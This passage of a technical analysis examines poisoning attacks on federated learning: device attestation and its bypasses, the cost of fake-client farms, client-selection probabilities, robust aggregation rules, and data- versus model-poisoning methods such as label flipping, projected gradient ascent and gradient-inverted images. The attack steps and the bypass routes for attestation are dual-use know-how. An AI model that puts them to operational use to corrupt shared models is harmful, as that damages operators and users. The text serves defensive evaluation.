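A successful check shows that a request came from the genuine app on an approved device whose operating system was intact when it started. It doesn't show that an ordinary person is using the device or that the training data is genuine. Someone who buys 1,000 phones and types nonsense on all of them can pass the check 1,000 times. Bonawitz and colleagues list content farms that use uncompromised phones as a concern their paper does not address. Anonymity makes these farms harder to prevent, because the server cannot limit each person to one client.

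Attestation is therefore a weak defence against data poisoning, which doesn't require any change to the phone's software. It is more useful against model poisoning, because an attacker usually has to weaken the phone's protections to alter the model updates it sends. But attestation might still miss malware that exploits a flaw after the phone has started normally, or malware that the manufacturer built in, as with the certified TV boxes in the XCPE botnet.

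Attackers might also undermine the check itself by obtaining a hardware key from a genuine device, or by using a real phone to answer checks on behalf of emulated ones. Google changes a device's verdict when it detects a compromised key or excessive activity, according to its *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*. Checking for excessive activity might expose a phone that answers for hundreds of fake clients. Google also offers developers an optional signal about a device's recent activity, which could help them find such phones themselves.

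Users face a different kind of Sybil attack, in which the operator creates the fake clients. Suppose a server may see only the total of 1,000 people's values. A dishonest operator could include one real person and simulate 999 others whose values are all zero, and the total would then be that person's value. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) propose attestation in the opposite direction, in which the server proves to the phone what software will process its data. The phone can then confirm that the software adds enough random noise to protect the phone's owner even if every other client is fake. But this doesn't tell the operator whether a phone's update is honest.

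### Device checks since 2019

In 2019, Android's attestation service was SafetyNet. Google later replaced it with Play Integrity, which gives developers more detail. With SafetyNet, xckevin, in *Android Play Integrity API*, a developer's blog post, explains, a server could not distinguish someone who had installed their own version of Android from a hostile environment, so many apps rejected both. Play Integrity can attach three labels to a device. On Android 13 and later, they mean the following:

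| Label | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Basic | The check took place on a physical Android device, but the operating system may be modified or uncertified |
| Device | The device is genuine and certified, its bootloader is locked, and it runs an operating system approved by its manufacturer |
| Strong | The device meets the previous standard and has had a security update in the last year |

Only the second and third labels help much against fake clients, because Google warns that when a device has only the basic label, it can't rule out that a real device is acting as a go-between for a virtual one.

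These definitions took effect in May 2025, when Google began requiring hardware-backed evidence for all three labels on Android 13 and later. Google had said the change would make the checks significantly harder and more expensive to bypass (Android Developers Blog, 2024). Before then, developers chose whether to require such evidence, and banking apps often did, according to Android Authority. On older versions of Android, the checks still rely only partly on hardware. Google can also issue temporary verdicts based on other signals when hardware-backed signals are unavailable.

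Requiring the strong label would exclude more attackers, but also more honest users. Google estimated that the new rule about security updates would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5 percent. Most of the excluded phones would be ones that no longer receive updates. If their owners type differently from other people, a keyboard model trained without their data would work less well for them.

Developers choose whether to use Play Integrity and what to do with its results, since the service doesn't block anyone by itself. Any Android developer can make up to 10,000 requests a day, which is plenty for a small app, but only those who publish on Google Play can ask for a higher limit. The service also requires Google's software on the device, so it can't check most cheap cameras and routers, or phones sold without that software.

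Some federated learning platforms include device checks. *Project Florida* (2023) describes one that requires each device to pass attestation before it joins a training task. The platform can check verdicts from Google's and Huawei's attestation services. It also supports Python and JavaScript clients, which could run on ordinary computers where neither service is available, so an operator would need another way to check those clients.

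Researchers are still working on stronger checks. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes attestation as a defence against malicious clients. A check that covered the training as well as the phone and the app would make model poisoning much harder, but it still couldn't show that the training data was genuine.

### How many fake clients an attacker would need

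If a system has $N$ genuine clients and an attacker wants $F$ fake ones to make up 10 percent of the total, then

$$\frac{F}{N+F} = 0.1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = \frac{N}{9}.$$

The table rounds up the number of fake clients. It assumes for illustration that one computer can run 20 emulated phones, and uses the sceptics' price of $25 for a real phone.

| Genuine clients | Fake clients needed | Computers running emulators | Cost of real phones instead |
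|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 112 | 6 | $2,800 |
| 1 million | 111,112 | 5,556 | $2.8 million |
| 1 billion | 111,111,112 | 5.6 million | $2.8 billion |

Cao and Gong calculate the percentage differently, dividing the number of fake clients by the number of genuine ones. By their definition, 10 percent would be 100 fake clients for 1,000 genuine ones, 100,000 for 1 million, and 100 million for 1 billion.

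An app with 1,000 users and no device checks is exposed, since an attacker could create enough fake clients with a handful of computers. Attestation would help less than it does for a large app, because a determined attacker could easily afford $2,800. A small operator would also need to limit how many clients one person can enrol, for example by verifying accounts, even though this would make participation less anonymous.

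Needing 5,556 computers to attack an app with a million users would be a substantial obstacle, but an attacker might not need that many. Genuine phones are available only part of the time, while an emulator can be available all day. Bonawitz and colleagues report that up to tens of thousands of devices might check in with the server during a given period, and that the server typically selected a few hundred of them. If 20,000 genuine phones were waiting, 2,223 fake clients would make up 10 percent of the pool, and an attacker running 20 per computer would need 112 computers. A large app without device checks could therefore be much easier to attack than its number of users suggests.

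With effective attestation, the attacker would need 2,223 real phones for the same attack, which would cost about $56,000. A rival company could afford that, so fake clients remain possible even against a well-protected operator. But that attacker would face most of the difficulties of controlling compromised phones, as the sceptics' argument requires.

Networks of cheap devices are more exposed to fake clients if their hardware has no protected key, because the server cannot reliably tell a real camera from a program imitating one. Consortia of organisations are the least exposed because their members, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge, are usually verified institutions such as banks and hospitals. An attacker would have to invent an institution and persuade the other members to admit it.

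## What random client selection does to an attack

An attacker who controls some clients, whether compromised or fake, cannot use them until the server selects them. Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on this wait to protect plain averaging, but its length depends on how many clients the server selects each round.

### Counting malicious clients in a round

Suppose a system has $N$ enrolled clients, $M$ of them malicious, and the server selects $n$ at random for each round. Write $X$ for the number of malicious clients it selects. The server can choose its $n$ clients in $\binom{N}{n}$ ways. To get exactly $k$ malicious ones, it must pick $k$ of the $M$ malicious clients and $n-k$ of the $N-M$ honest ones, so

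$$P(X=k) = \frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{N-M}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution. In a population much larger than a round, picking one client hardly changes the mix of those that remain. With $q = M/N$ as the malicious fraction, the formula is then very close to the simpler binomial one:

$$P(X=k) \approx \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

If each round selects $n$ clients and a fraction $q$ of all clients is malicious, a round contains $nq$ malicious clients on average. The probability that it contains at least one is about $1-(1-q)^n$, and the average number of rounds until one is first selected is 1 divided by that probability. The table uses $q$ = 0.01 percent, the sceptics' limit for model poisoning.

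| Clients per round | Average number malicious | Chance of at least one | Average wait for the first | Share of the round if one appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 200 rounds | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 10.5 rounds | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 2.5 rounds | 0.02% |

Larger rounds are more likely to include a malicious client, and under plain averaging one extreme update can ruin the model however many honest updates accompany it. But the malicious share of clients also varies less from round to round when rounds are larger. If a fraction $q$ of all clients is malicious and each round selects $n$ clients at random, the standard deviation of that share is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, so selecting 100 times as many clients reduces it to a tenth.

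Rules such as the median break down when about half of the clients in a round are malicious, so they benefit when the malicious share stays steady from round to round. Suppose 10 percent of a large population is malicious and training lasts 500 rounds. If the server selects 10 clients per round, there is a 56 percent chance that malicious clients make up half or more of at least one round. If it selects 20, the chance is 0.4 percent.

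### Why small rounds favour plain averaging

With 0.01 percent of clients malicious, an average of 2.5 of the 25,000 selections in the sceptics' FEMNIST experiment (500 rounds of 50 clients) would be malicious. The chance of none is

$$(1-0.0001)^{25{,}000} \approx e^{-2.5} \approx 0.08.$$

The chance that the attack never reached the model in a given run is about 11 percent if the researchers rounded 3.4 malicious clients down to three, and 5 percent if they rounded up to four. Either way, the attack should have reached the model in roughly nine runs out of ten.

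How often an attack reaches the model depends on $nq$, the average number of malicious clients in a round. This average is 0.5 both for rounds of 5,000 clients with 0.01 percent malicious and for rounds of 50 with 1 percent malicious. An operator with rounds of 5,000 and 0.01 percent malicious clients should therefore judge plain averaging by the sceptics' results at 1 percent, where model poisoning did serious damage, rather than at 0.01 percent.

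Shejwalkar and colleagues saw the effect of larger rounds in their tests. But they didn't apply it to their main conclusion about production systems, even though they say such systems may select up to 5,000 clients at a time.

Gboard waits for at least 6,500 phones in each round, so if 0.01 percent of phones were malicious, about 48 percent of rounds would include at least one of them. If selection were uniform, 2,000 rounds of that size would include a single malicious phone about 16 times in the smallest Gboard population, and the phone would have a 54 percent chance of taking part at least once in the largest. Gboard's main protection against a single enormous update is therefore its limit on the length of updates, provided the attacker cannot bypass it.

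### What the highest accuracy measures

Shejwalkar and colleagues score each run by its best round, so their measure of attack impact leaves out any later drop in accuracy. Suppose a FEMNIST model reaches 80 percent accuracy by round 200. The server then selects a malicious client, and the model does no better than guessing for the remaining 300 rounds. The best accuracy without an attack was 82.4 percent, so the measured attack impact is 2.4 points, although the finished model is useless.

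When the server uses plain averaging, this metric mostly measures how far training had progressed before a malicious client was first selected. In the FEMNIST experiment, this happens after 200 rounds on average, but there is a 22 percent chance of it happening within the first 50. One run might lose 2 points and another 10 through luck alone. This could explain the paper's conflicting figures for model poisoning, but not those for data poisoning.

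Accuracy after the final round would look much worse. If 92 percent of runs end with a model that does no better than random guessing among 62 characters, accuracy falls by an average of about 74 percentage points.

Honest updates cannot repair a model after an update multiplied by $10^{20}$, so an attacker's client selected in round 50 would ruin the finished model as surely as one selected in round 499. The objection that Cao and Gong attribute to sceptics, that honest updates eliminate the damage from selections before the last rounds of training, therefore understates the problem.

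The best-round metric still suits an operator who can go back to a saved copy of the model after each collapse, which loses little work with rounds of 50 clients. If the operator saves a copy every ten rounds and notices each collapse at once, two or three collapses will undo fewer than 30 rounds of training.

With rounds of 5,000, the same schedule would almost stop training. The server would need ten rounds in a row without a malicious client to reach the next saved copy, and the chance of that is 0.7 percent. It would have to run about 375 rounds on average to advance by ten. Saving and testing a copy after every round would work better, but the operator would still throw away 39 percent of its rounds. Rejecting absurdly large updates would waste much less work.

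### An attack that lasts five rounds

Chen and colleagues argue that random selection makes an attack over several successive rounds "almost impossible". They consider a system that selects 10 percent of its clients each round and calculate the chance of a five-round attack as $0.1^5$, or 0.001 percent.

That is the chance that the server selects one named client in five given rounds. An attacker with several clients needs only one of them to appear in each round. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 10. The chance that a round contains no malicious client is

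$$\frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.33,$$

so the chance of at least one in each of five successive rounds is about $0.67^5$, or 13 percent. Many attackers would not care which five rounds these were, and training gives them hundreds of opportunities. The table covers most of the malicious fractions that Chen and colleagues use in their own experiments.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | At least one in a given round | At least one in each of five given rounds | Five such rounds in a row at some point in 500 |
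|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.15% | 43% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.2% | 98% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | Almost 100% |

The malicious clients would have to coordinate, since a different one might continue the attack in each round. Chen and colleagues allow for this by letting these clients share their past updates with one another.

Their conclusion holds better for a large system with few clients per round. At a malicious fraction of 0.01 percent and 50 clients per round, the chance of at least one malicious client in each of five given consecutive rounds is about 3 in a trillion. With 5,000 clients per round, it is 0.9 percent, and the chance that this happens in some five consecutive rounds out of 500 is about 95 percent. But each malicious client would then be one of 5,000 and would have little influence unless it could send a very large update.

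Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99 percent chance of getting at least four among the ten selected. That matches the binomial formula, which is only an approximation for so small a population. The exact hypergeometric formula gives 69. Both numbers are far more than any realistic attacker would control, but 99 percent is a demanding requirement. An attacker with 40 clients would have four in a round on average, and at least four about 63 percent of the time.

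### Regular and random attacks

Many experiments remove the randomness of client selection by having one malicious client take part at regular intervals. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested how much this changes the results. Kairouz later became one of the four sceptics.

They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and selected 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read 7s written by certain people as 1s. In one version, the server selected clients at random. In the other, exactly one attacker took part every $f$ rounds, where

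$$f = \frac{1}{qn}.$$

Both versions select the same number of malicious clients on average. In the regular version, an attacker appears in every round when 3.3 percent of clients are malicious and in every tenth round when 0.33 percent are.

Random selection with the same fractions spreads attackers less evenly across rounds. When attackers make up 3.3 percent of clients, about 37 percent of rounds contain no attacker and 26 percent contain two or more. At 0.33 percent, there is a 14 percent chance that more than 20 rounds pass before an attacker is selected again.

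Sun and colleagues found that the regular attack and the one under random selection behaved similarly, although the regular attack was slightly more effective, probably because random selection wastes some of the attackers. When several appeared in the same round, they divided one malicious update among themselves, and long gaps between attacks gave honest clients more time to correct the model. The researchers used the regular attack for the rest of their analysis because it favoured the attacker and made the effect of each attack easier to see.

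Regular timing alone seems to exaggerate the danger only a little, at least in this experiment. How often the attacker takes part matters much more, and backdoors became less successful when fewer than 1 percent of clients were malicious.

An attack every tenth round can be realistic, though. Sun and colleagues suggest that a phone system might have ten million clients or more and select 100 to 1,000 at a time. With ten million phones and 1,000 selected per round, an attacker who controlled 0.01 percent of the phones would appear in about one round in ten. To replace the whole model, the attacker would have to multiply its update by about 1,000, compared with about 30 in the experiment. The larger multiplier makes no difference under plain averaging, but it matters a great deal if the server limits the length of updates.

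Regular timing also makes it easier to tell which of two attacks is stronger, because results vary less between runs. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends it for this reason. But an operator also needs to know how much the results vary, because it will train its model only once or a few times.

Tests of randomly timed attacks can be unrealistic too. In the CIFAR10 test in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), the attacker took part in 100 of the first 500 rounds, chosen at random. After those 500 rounds, the new attack's backdoor worked about 65 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for an older attack. But the experiment guaranteed the attacker a fifth of the rounds. With 50 clients per round, an attacker would need to control about 0.45 percent of all clients to appear that often, which is 45 times the sceptics' limit for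 model poisoning. With 1,000 clients per round, it would need only about 0.022 percent.

### How many clients a robust rule needs

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the classical guarantees for robust rules assume the number of malicious clients stays within a fixed limit in every round. A random draw of clients can exceed that limit even when malicious clients are a small minority overall.

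Allouah and colleagues start with the extreme case of a server that selects one client per round. If that client is malicious, no aggregation rule can help, because there is no other update to compare with. Training is therefore safe only if the server never selects a malicious client. If a fraction $q$ of clients is malicious, the probability of this over $T$ rounds is $(1-q)^T$. Over 500 rounds, that is 95 percent if 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, but 0.7 percent if 1 percent are.

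For larger rounds, suppose the server's rule can withstand up to $b$ malicious clients, where $b/n$ is more than $q$ but less than a half. Allouah and colleagues prove that no round exceeds this limit, with probability at least $p$, if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\left(\frac{T}{1-p}\right)}{D\left(\frac{b}{n},\,q\right)}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

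$D$ measures how far the malicious share that the rule can withstand lies above the average malicious share. A small round is enough when this gap is wide, but when it is narrow, the server has to select more clients so that a round's malicious share rarely reaches the rule's limit by chance.

The next table applies this formula to 1,000 rounds, a malicious fraction of 0.01 percent and a 99 percent chance of success.

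| Clients per round | Malicious clients the rule must withstand | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 7 | 0.14% |

When a round becomes 100 times larger, the number of malicious clients to prepare for rises only from 3 to 7, so their share of the round falls sharply. A server with large rounds can therefore use a rule that discards very little information from honest clients.

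Allouah and colleagues also calculate how many clients are enough for some suitable $b$ to exist at all:

$$n_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(\frac{4T}{1-p}\right)}{D\left(\frac{1}{2},\,q\right)} \right\rceil + 2.$$

For 1,000 rounds and a 99 percent chance of success, this gives 6 clients per round if 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, 10 if 1 percent are, 28 if 10 percent are and 634 if 40 percent are. They prove that if a server selects less than some constant fraction of the calculated number, the chance of exceeding the limit is higher than the operator allowed.

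Sampling only the minimum number of clients can also mean discarding most of the values they send. In one of their experiments, 15 of 150 clients were malicious and training lasted 500 rounds. The formula gave a minimum of 26 clients per round, with a rule that could withstand 11 malicious ones, although only two or three would be malicious on average. A trimmed mean set to this level discards the 11 highest and 11 lowest values of each parameter and averages the remaining four.

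Selecting more clients reduces this waste. It also improves the guarantee, because the error that malicious clients can cause is proportional to $b/n$. The guarantee stops improving significantly once $b/n$ is within a constant multiple of the true malicious fraction. In an example from Allouah and colleagues with 1,000 clients, 20 percent of them malicious, selecting about 200 per round is enough to reach that point.

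In a test on part of FEMNIST with 30 of 150 clients malicious, even a strengthened trimmed mean failed when the server selected fewer than 30 clients per round. The formula for the minimum is cautious, since it gives 57 clients per round for a 99 percent chance of success over the same 500 rounds.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) argues that earlier theory requires participation rates that are too high for efficient communication. This is a serious problem if close to half of the clients may be malicious, but it matters much less for a phone system that already selects thousands of clients at a time and in which at most 1 percent are malicious.

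The same paper warns that the chance of at least one round with a malicious majority grows exponentially with the number of rounds. More precisely, the chance of avoiding such a round shrinks exponentially, but at realistic fractions of malicious clients it shrinks too slowly to matter. If 0.01 percent of clients are malicious, the chance that they make up half of a 50-client round is about $10^{-86}$.

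*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) describes a method that limits how far the clients' gradients can appear to change from one round to the next, so that even rounds with a malicious majority can do only limited damage. Allouah and colleagues criticised the 2023 paper that introduced this approach because its analysis has all clients take part in some rounds, which is feasible for ten companies but not for ten million phones.

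All these guarantees require the operator to know an upper limit on the fraction of clients that are malicious. They also assume that every client is equally likely to be selected, which is false if the attacker's phones are available more often than honest ones. If honest phones are available a tenth of the time and the attacker's phones are always available, an attacker with 0.01 percent of all phones has about 0.1 percent of the available ones. Its chance of having at least one phone selected in a round of 1,000 then rises from 10 to 63 percent. The operator should therefore base these calculations on the attacker's likely share of available phones.

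## Poisoning the data compared with poisoning the update

Once the server selects a malicious client, the damage depends on how much of that client the attacker controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect data poisoning to reach ten times as many phones as model poisoning, but to do much less harm per phone.

### What each kind of access allows

| What the attacker can do on the phone | What it can change | What still limits the update |
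|---|---|---|
| Type, or inject keystrokes | The text the app sees | The app's choice of what to keep, and the training program |
| Write to the app's stored data | The content and number of training examples | The training program |
| Replace part of the training program | Whatever that part controls, such as the order of the examples | The rest of the program |
| Control the whole training process | The update itself | Only the server's checks |

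A model that predicts the next word learns from what people type, so the correct answer for each example is the word the person typed next. Anyone can give the model a false answer by typing the wrong word.

A model with one parameter shows how much the training program restrains such an attacker. Suppose the parameter $w$ is 2.00 and the model estimates the chance that a user will accept a suggested word as

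$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}} \approx 0.88.$$

Let $y$ be 1 if the user accepts the word and 0 if not. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual measure of error, training on one example changes $w$ by $0.1\,(y-p)$. A genuine acceptance raises $w$ by 0.012, and a false rejection lowers it by 0.088. No example can change $w$ by more than 0.1, because $y$ is either 0 or 1 and $p$ lies between them.

The attacker can supply more false examples, but each one changes the parameter less than the last because the model already predicts a rejection more strongly. The parameter is about −1.8 after 100 false rejections and only about −6.9 after 10,000. Averaged over 6,500 clients, the update from 10,000 examples lowers the shared parameter by about 0.001. An attacker who controls the training process could instead send an update of −1 million, which would lower it by about 154.

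This limit depends on the form of the model and the inputs it accepts. If the model multiplied its parameter by a user-supplied number, a single example with a large enough number could produce a large update.

### Flipping labels and training in reverse

Shejwalkar and colleagues' data poisoning attacks give genuine examples false labels. The static version follows a fixed rule. If a dataset has an even number $C$ of labels, numbered from 0, the attack changes label $y$ to $C-1-y$. With ten labels, for example, 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. The dynamic version gives each example the label to which a stand-in for the shared model assigns the lowest probability.

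The attacker then chooses how much flipped data to use. More of it makes the update longer and more harmful. To get enough, the attacker pools the data of all its clients, makes extra copies with random noise added to the inputs, and flips the labels of those too.

For model poisoning, they designed projected gradient ascent, which works as follows:

1. The attacker computes honest updates from the genuine data on its own clients and takes their average length, $\tau$.
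2. Starting from the current shared model, it runs training in reverse, moving the parameters at each step in the direction that increases the model's errors.
3. It subtracts the model it started from, which leaves a harmful update $\Delta'$, and scales this to length $\tau$.
4. It tries a range of multiples $\gamma$ of the harmful update and simulates the server's aggregation rule on each. It keeps the multiple that moves the result furthest from the honest average.

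If $A$ is the server's rule, $m$ the number of malicious clients in the round and $\bar\Delta$ the average of the honest updates the attacker has computed, the last step is

$$\gamma^* = \arg\max_{\gamma}\,\bigl\lVert A(\underbrace{\gamma\Delta',\dots,\gamma\Delta'}_{m},\ \text{honest updates}) - \bar\Delta \bigr\rVert_2 .$$

Both attacks are tuned to the server's rule:

| Server's rule | Amount of flipped data | Size of the fabricated update |
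|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Very large | Multiplied by an enormous number |
| Norm bounding | Large | Exactly the permitted length |
| Trimmed mean | Large | The multiple that shifts the trimmed mean furthest |
| Multi-Krum | 0.5 to 3 times an honest client's data | The largest multiple at which Multi-Krum keeps every malicious update |

Multi-Krum needs different treatment because it discards whole updates that look unusual. On FEMNIST, where honest clients held about 24 examples on average, it accepted most poisoned updates computed from about ten flipped examples, but rejected most once the number of flipped examples rose slightly above the honest average.

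When 1 percent of clients were malicious and honest clients held reasonably large datasets (50 examples for CIFAR10 and 200 for FEMNIST), plain averaging withstood all the data poisoning attacks but not model poisoning. This supports the claim that data poisoning is much weaker than model poisoning against a server with no defence, at least when the attacker only flips labels.

### Limiting how much data each client contributes

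Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied the size of each malicious client's dataset from 1 to 10,000 times the honest average, and the damage rose only slightly. They call the losses on FEMNIST and CIFAR10 negligible under every rule when up to 1 percent of clients are malicious, even at 1,000 times the honest average.

This is hard to reconcile with their main results. A thousand times the FEMNIST average is about 20,000 examples, the amount they used in the test where 0.1 percent of clients lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by 2 or 5 points (different parts of the paper give different figures). They also conclude that capping each client's data is a "highly effective" defence, but a cap would prevent little damage if dataset size hardly matters at realistic fractions of malicious clients.

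There is still a good reason for a cap, because a client with more data takes more training steps and the ordinary aggregation rule also gives its update more weight. The table below uses the FEMNIST training settings, in which each client goes through its data five times in batches of ten. The other assumptions are that the server selects 50 clients, one of them malicious, and weights their updates by the amount of data, and that each honest client holds 20 examples.

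| Examples on the malicious client | Training steps | Share of the weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 50 | 9% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 95% |

The third row is 100 times the honest average, which the sceptics consider the most a phone could realistically process. Under a weighted average, one such client would outweigh the other 49 together. A useful cap would therefore have to be much closer to what an ordinary user holds, and the operator would lose some data from its heaviest users.

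The phone's training program can enforce the cap against an attacker who poisons only the data, because that attacker does not change the program. An attacker who controls the program can ignore the cap and report any number of examples, so the server should also limit the weight it gives to each client.

### When plain averaging beats a robust rule

A robust rule may do more harm than the attack, because false data can move an update only so far. Suppose updates computed from valid data always lie between −1 and 1. Six of ten clients never use a certain word and send 0 for its parameter. Three use it often and send 1. The tenth is malicious and sends −1. The average of the nine honest updates is 0.33.

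Plain averaging gives 0.20. The median gives 0 because it discards the values from the three people who use the word. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives 0.25, which is better than plain averaging, but one that drops two at each end gives 0.17. An operator who sets the rule to withstand more attackers than are present can therefore get a result further from the honest one than plain averaging would give.

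This happens only when honest clients differ a lot and the attacker must use valid data. If the tenth client could send −1,000, plain averaging would give −99.7 and the median would still give 0. An operator therefore needs to know which kind of poisoning it faces before choosing an aggregation rule.

### When false data can produce any result

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who controls only the data can achieve the same result as one who can send arbitrary updates. They therefore dispute the idea that attackers who can send arbitrary updates are unrealistic.

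Their proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client $n$ keeps a local model $\theta_n$ as well as helping to train the shared model $\rho$. With the simplest of the penalties they consider, training minimises

$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert_2^2 .$$

The first sum measures how badly each local model fits its client's data $D_n$. The second penalises differences between the local models and the shared one, with strength $\lambda$. For fixed local models, the best shared model is their average.

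Suppose each model has one parameter and predicts an output by multiplying the input by that parameter. Nine honest clients have so much data that their local models hardly change, and their parameters add up to 0.90. An attacker who wants the shared parameter to be −1 needs its local parameter to be −10.9. It can create examples with an input of 1 and an output of −10.9, and with enough of them its unaltered training program will reach −10.9. If the app rejects outputs below −1, the attacker can use inputs of 0.05 and outputs of −0.545. These examples fit the same parameter, but each one changes the model less during training, so the attacker needs more of them.

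The general theorem says that if a stream of malicious updates can bring the shared model to a chosen target, then some poisoned dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. It requires the following conditions:

- The error on each client's data is a convex function of the parameters, which means that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
- The learning rate is constant, and the malicious updates settle down to a fixed value.
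- A client with enough data can make its local model as close as it likes to the one it prefers, whatever data the others hold.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. Deep neural networks generally don't. For example, swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so no single set of parameters fits the client's data best. The theory can cover the last layer of a network if the others stay fixed. The attacker must then find inputs that produce chosen values inside the network, perhaps by using an image generator.

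The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) summarises the result as proof that data and model poisoning are equivalent. That claim is too broad for a system that trains a whole neural network.

The theorem also sets no limit on how much data the attacker can use. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single example is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its output in proportion to the square of that number. A simple check for outliers could catch such an example. The attacker can use examples of ordinary size instead, but the number of examples required then grows with the square of the number of users. Going from ten users to a million multiplies the number of examples by about 10 billion. A cap on each client's data would make an attack with ordinary examples impossible long before the system reached the size of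 Gboard.

In a small system, the same method can work with relatively few false examples. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits with ten honest users, who held 60,000 examples between them, and one attacker. With 2,000 false examples, the attacker made the shared model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Some of the false images had pixel values outside the valid range. An attack that used only valid images worked equally well but needed far more of them.

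Because of the equivalence, known limits on what any defence can achieve also apply to data poisoning. If $F$ of $N$ clients poison their data, no algorithm can guarantee that the shared model will be closer to the honest average than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest disagreement between honest clients. That is a ninth of the disagreement with one malicious client in ten, and about a thousandth with one in 1,000. The theorem shows that false data can be as dangerous as false updates in principle, but it doesn't undermine the sceptics' view that a few malicious phones among millions can do little with false data.

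### Images built to imitate a malicious update

The theorem does not cover neural networks, so *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tested them by experiment. The researchers borrowed a technique from attacks on privacy. An attacker who has the gradient that someone's images produced (the direction in which those images would move the parameters) can recover the images by searching for ones that would produce the same gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues started from a malicious gradient instead, and searched for images that would produce something close to it.

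There may be no image that produces a gradient close to the one the attacker wants. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so images can produce only a small fraction of possible gradients. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the pixels, within their valid range, to get as close as it can.

One study compared sending malicious gradients directly with sending images that imitate them. With 1 percent of each batch malicious and plain averaging, all three gradient attacks reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Two of the three did little when converted into images. The third, "Little is Enough", pushes each parameter just far enough from the honest average to avoid detection. Its image version made training collapse in three of four runs. With 5 percent of the batch malicious, the image version also greatly reduced accuracy under the Multi-Krum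 defense, which kept about 91 percent of the malicious contributions.

These results came from a basic training method that follows the average gradient directly. When Bouaziz and colleagues used Adam, a common method that rescales each step, the malicious gradients still reduced the network to guessing, but the images only slowed training and lowered accuracy somewhat. At 1 percent, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1 to about 66 percent. At 20 percent, it fell to between 61 and 63 percent, and the network took 17 to 34 passes through the data, instead of 4, to reach it. The attack was also weaker when the images had to resemble real ones.

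Shejwalkar and colleagues dismissed an earlier kind of optimised data poisoning because it took about ten days to compute and still didn't work. Label flipping was therefore the strongest data attack they tested, and Bouaziz and colleagues show that stronger ones exist. But the attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' work sees the current model at every training step and makes new images each time. On a phone, the attacker would have to read the model after each download and replace the stored data before training begins. Each phone then takes many training steps on its own, so images designed for the first step may work poorly at later ones.

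The test also assumed that 1 percent of every batch was malicious. If 0.1 percent of phones were malicious, a round of 6,500 would nearly always include a few attackers, but their share would be only a tenth of what the test assumed.

### Genuine data in a harmful order

*BadSampler* describes an attack that uses only genuine, correctly labelled data. Training programs normally pick examples at random, but the attacker changes the client's program to favour the examples that are hardest for the model. Because the data is genuine and the model still does well on the examples it trains on, the client's update is difficult to tell from an honest one, even though it makes the shared model worse on other examples.

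The attacker uses its own model to estimate how hard each example is, so it doesn't need the shared model's parameters. In the simpler version, it collects the hardest examples (64 in the main tests) and trains only on those. In the other version, a second program learns by trial and error how hard the chosen examples should be to cause the most errors on new data.

With 100 clients, 10 percent of them malicious and 10 percent selected in each round, the second version lowered a small network's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 59.1 to 39.8 percent. Ordinary label flipping lowered it to 57.2 percent. Three robust aggregation rules reduced the drop from 19 points to between 9 and 10. With 5 percent of clients malicious and plain averaging, the drop was 8.6 points.

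The paper presents these conditions as practical and cites Shejwalkar and colleagues for them. However, it sets the practical limit for data poisoning at 10 percent of clients, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues set it at 0.1 percent. The attack may work at 0.1 percent, but the experiments don't test it there.

*BadSampler* calls this data poisoning and stresses that the attacker needs only read access to the data. But the attacker also has to replace part of the training program, which the paper suggests could happen during development or maintenance. On a phone, that takes much more access than typing false text. Anyone who can change how the program picks examples may also be able to change the update, although the supplier of a data-loading component might not. A device check that covered the training program could also detect the replaced code.

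### Matching the attack to the attacker

People who use the app normally, including workers on a content farm with unmodified phones, can poison only the data and cannot see the model. Static label flipping with a realistic amount of data is a fair test of what they could do. The same goes for malware that can inject keystrokes but cannot reach the app's files.

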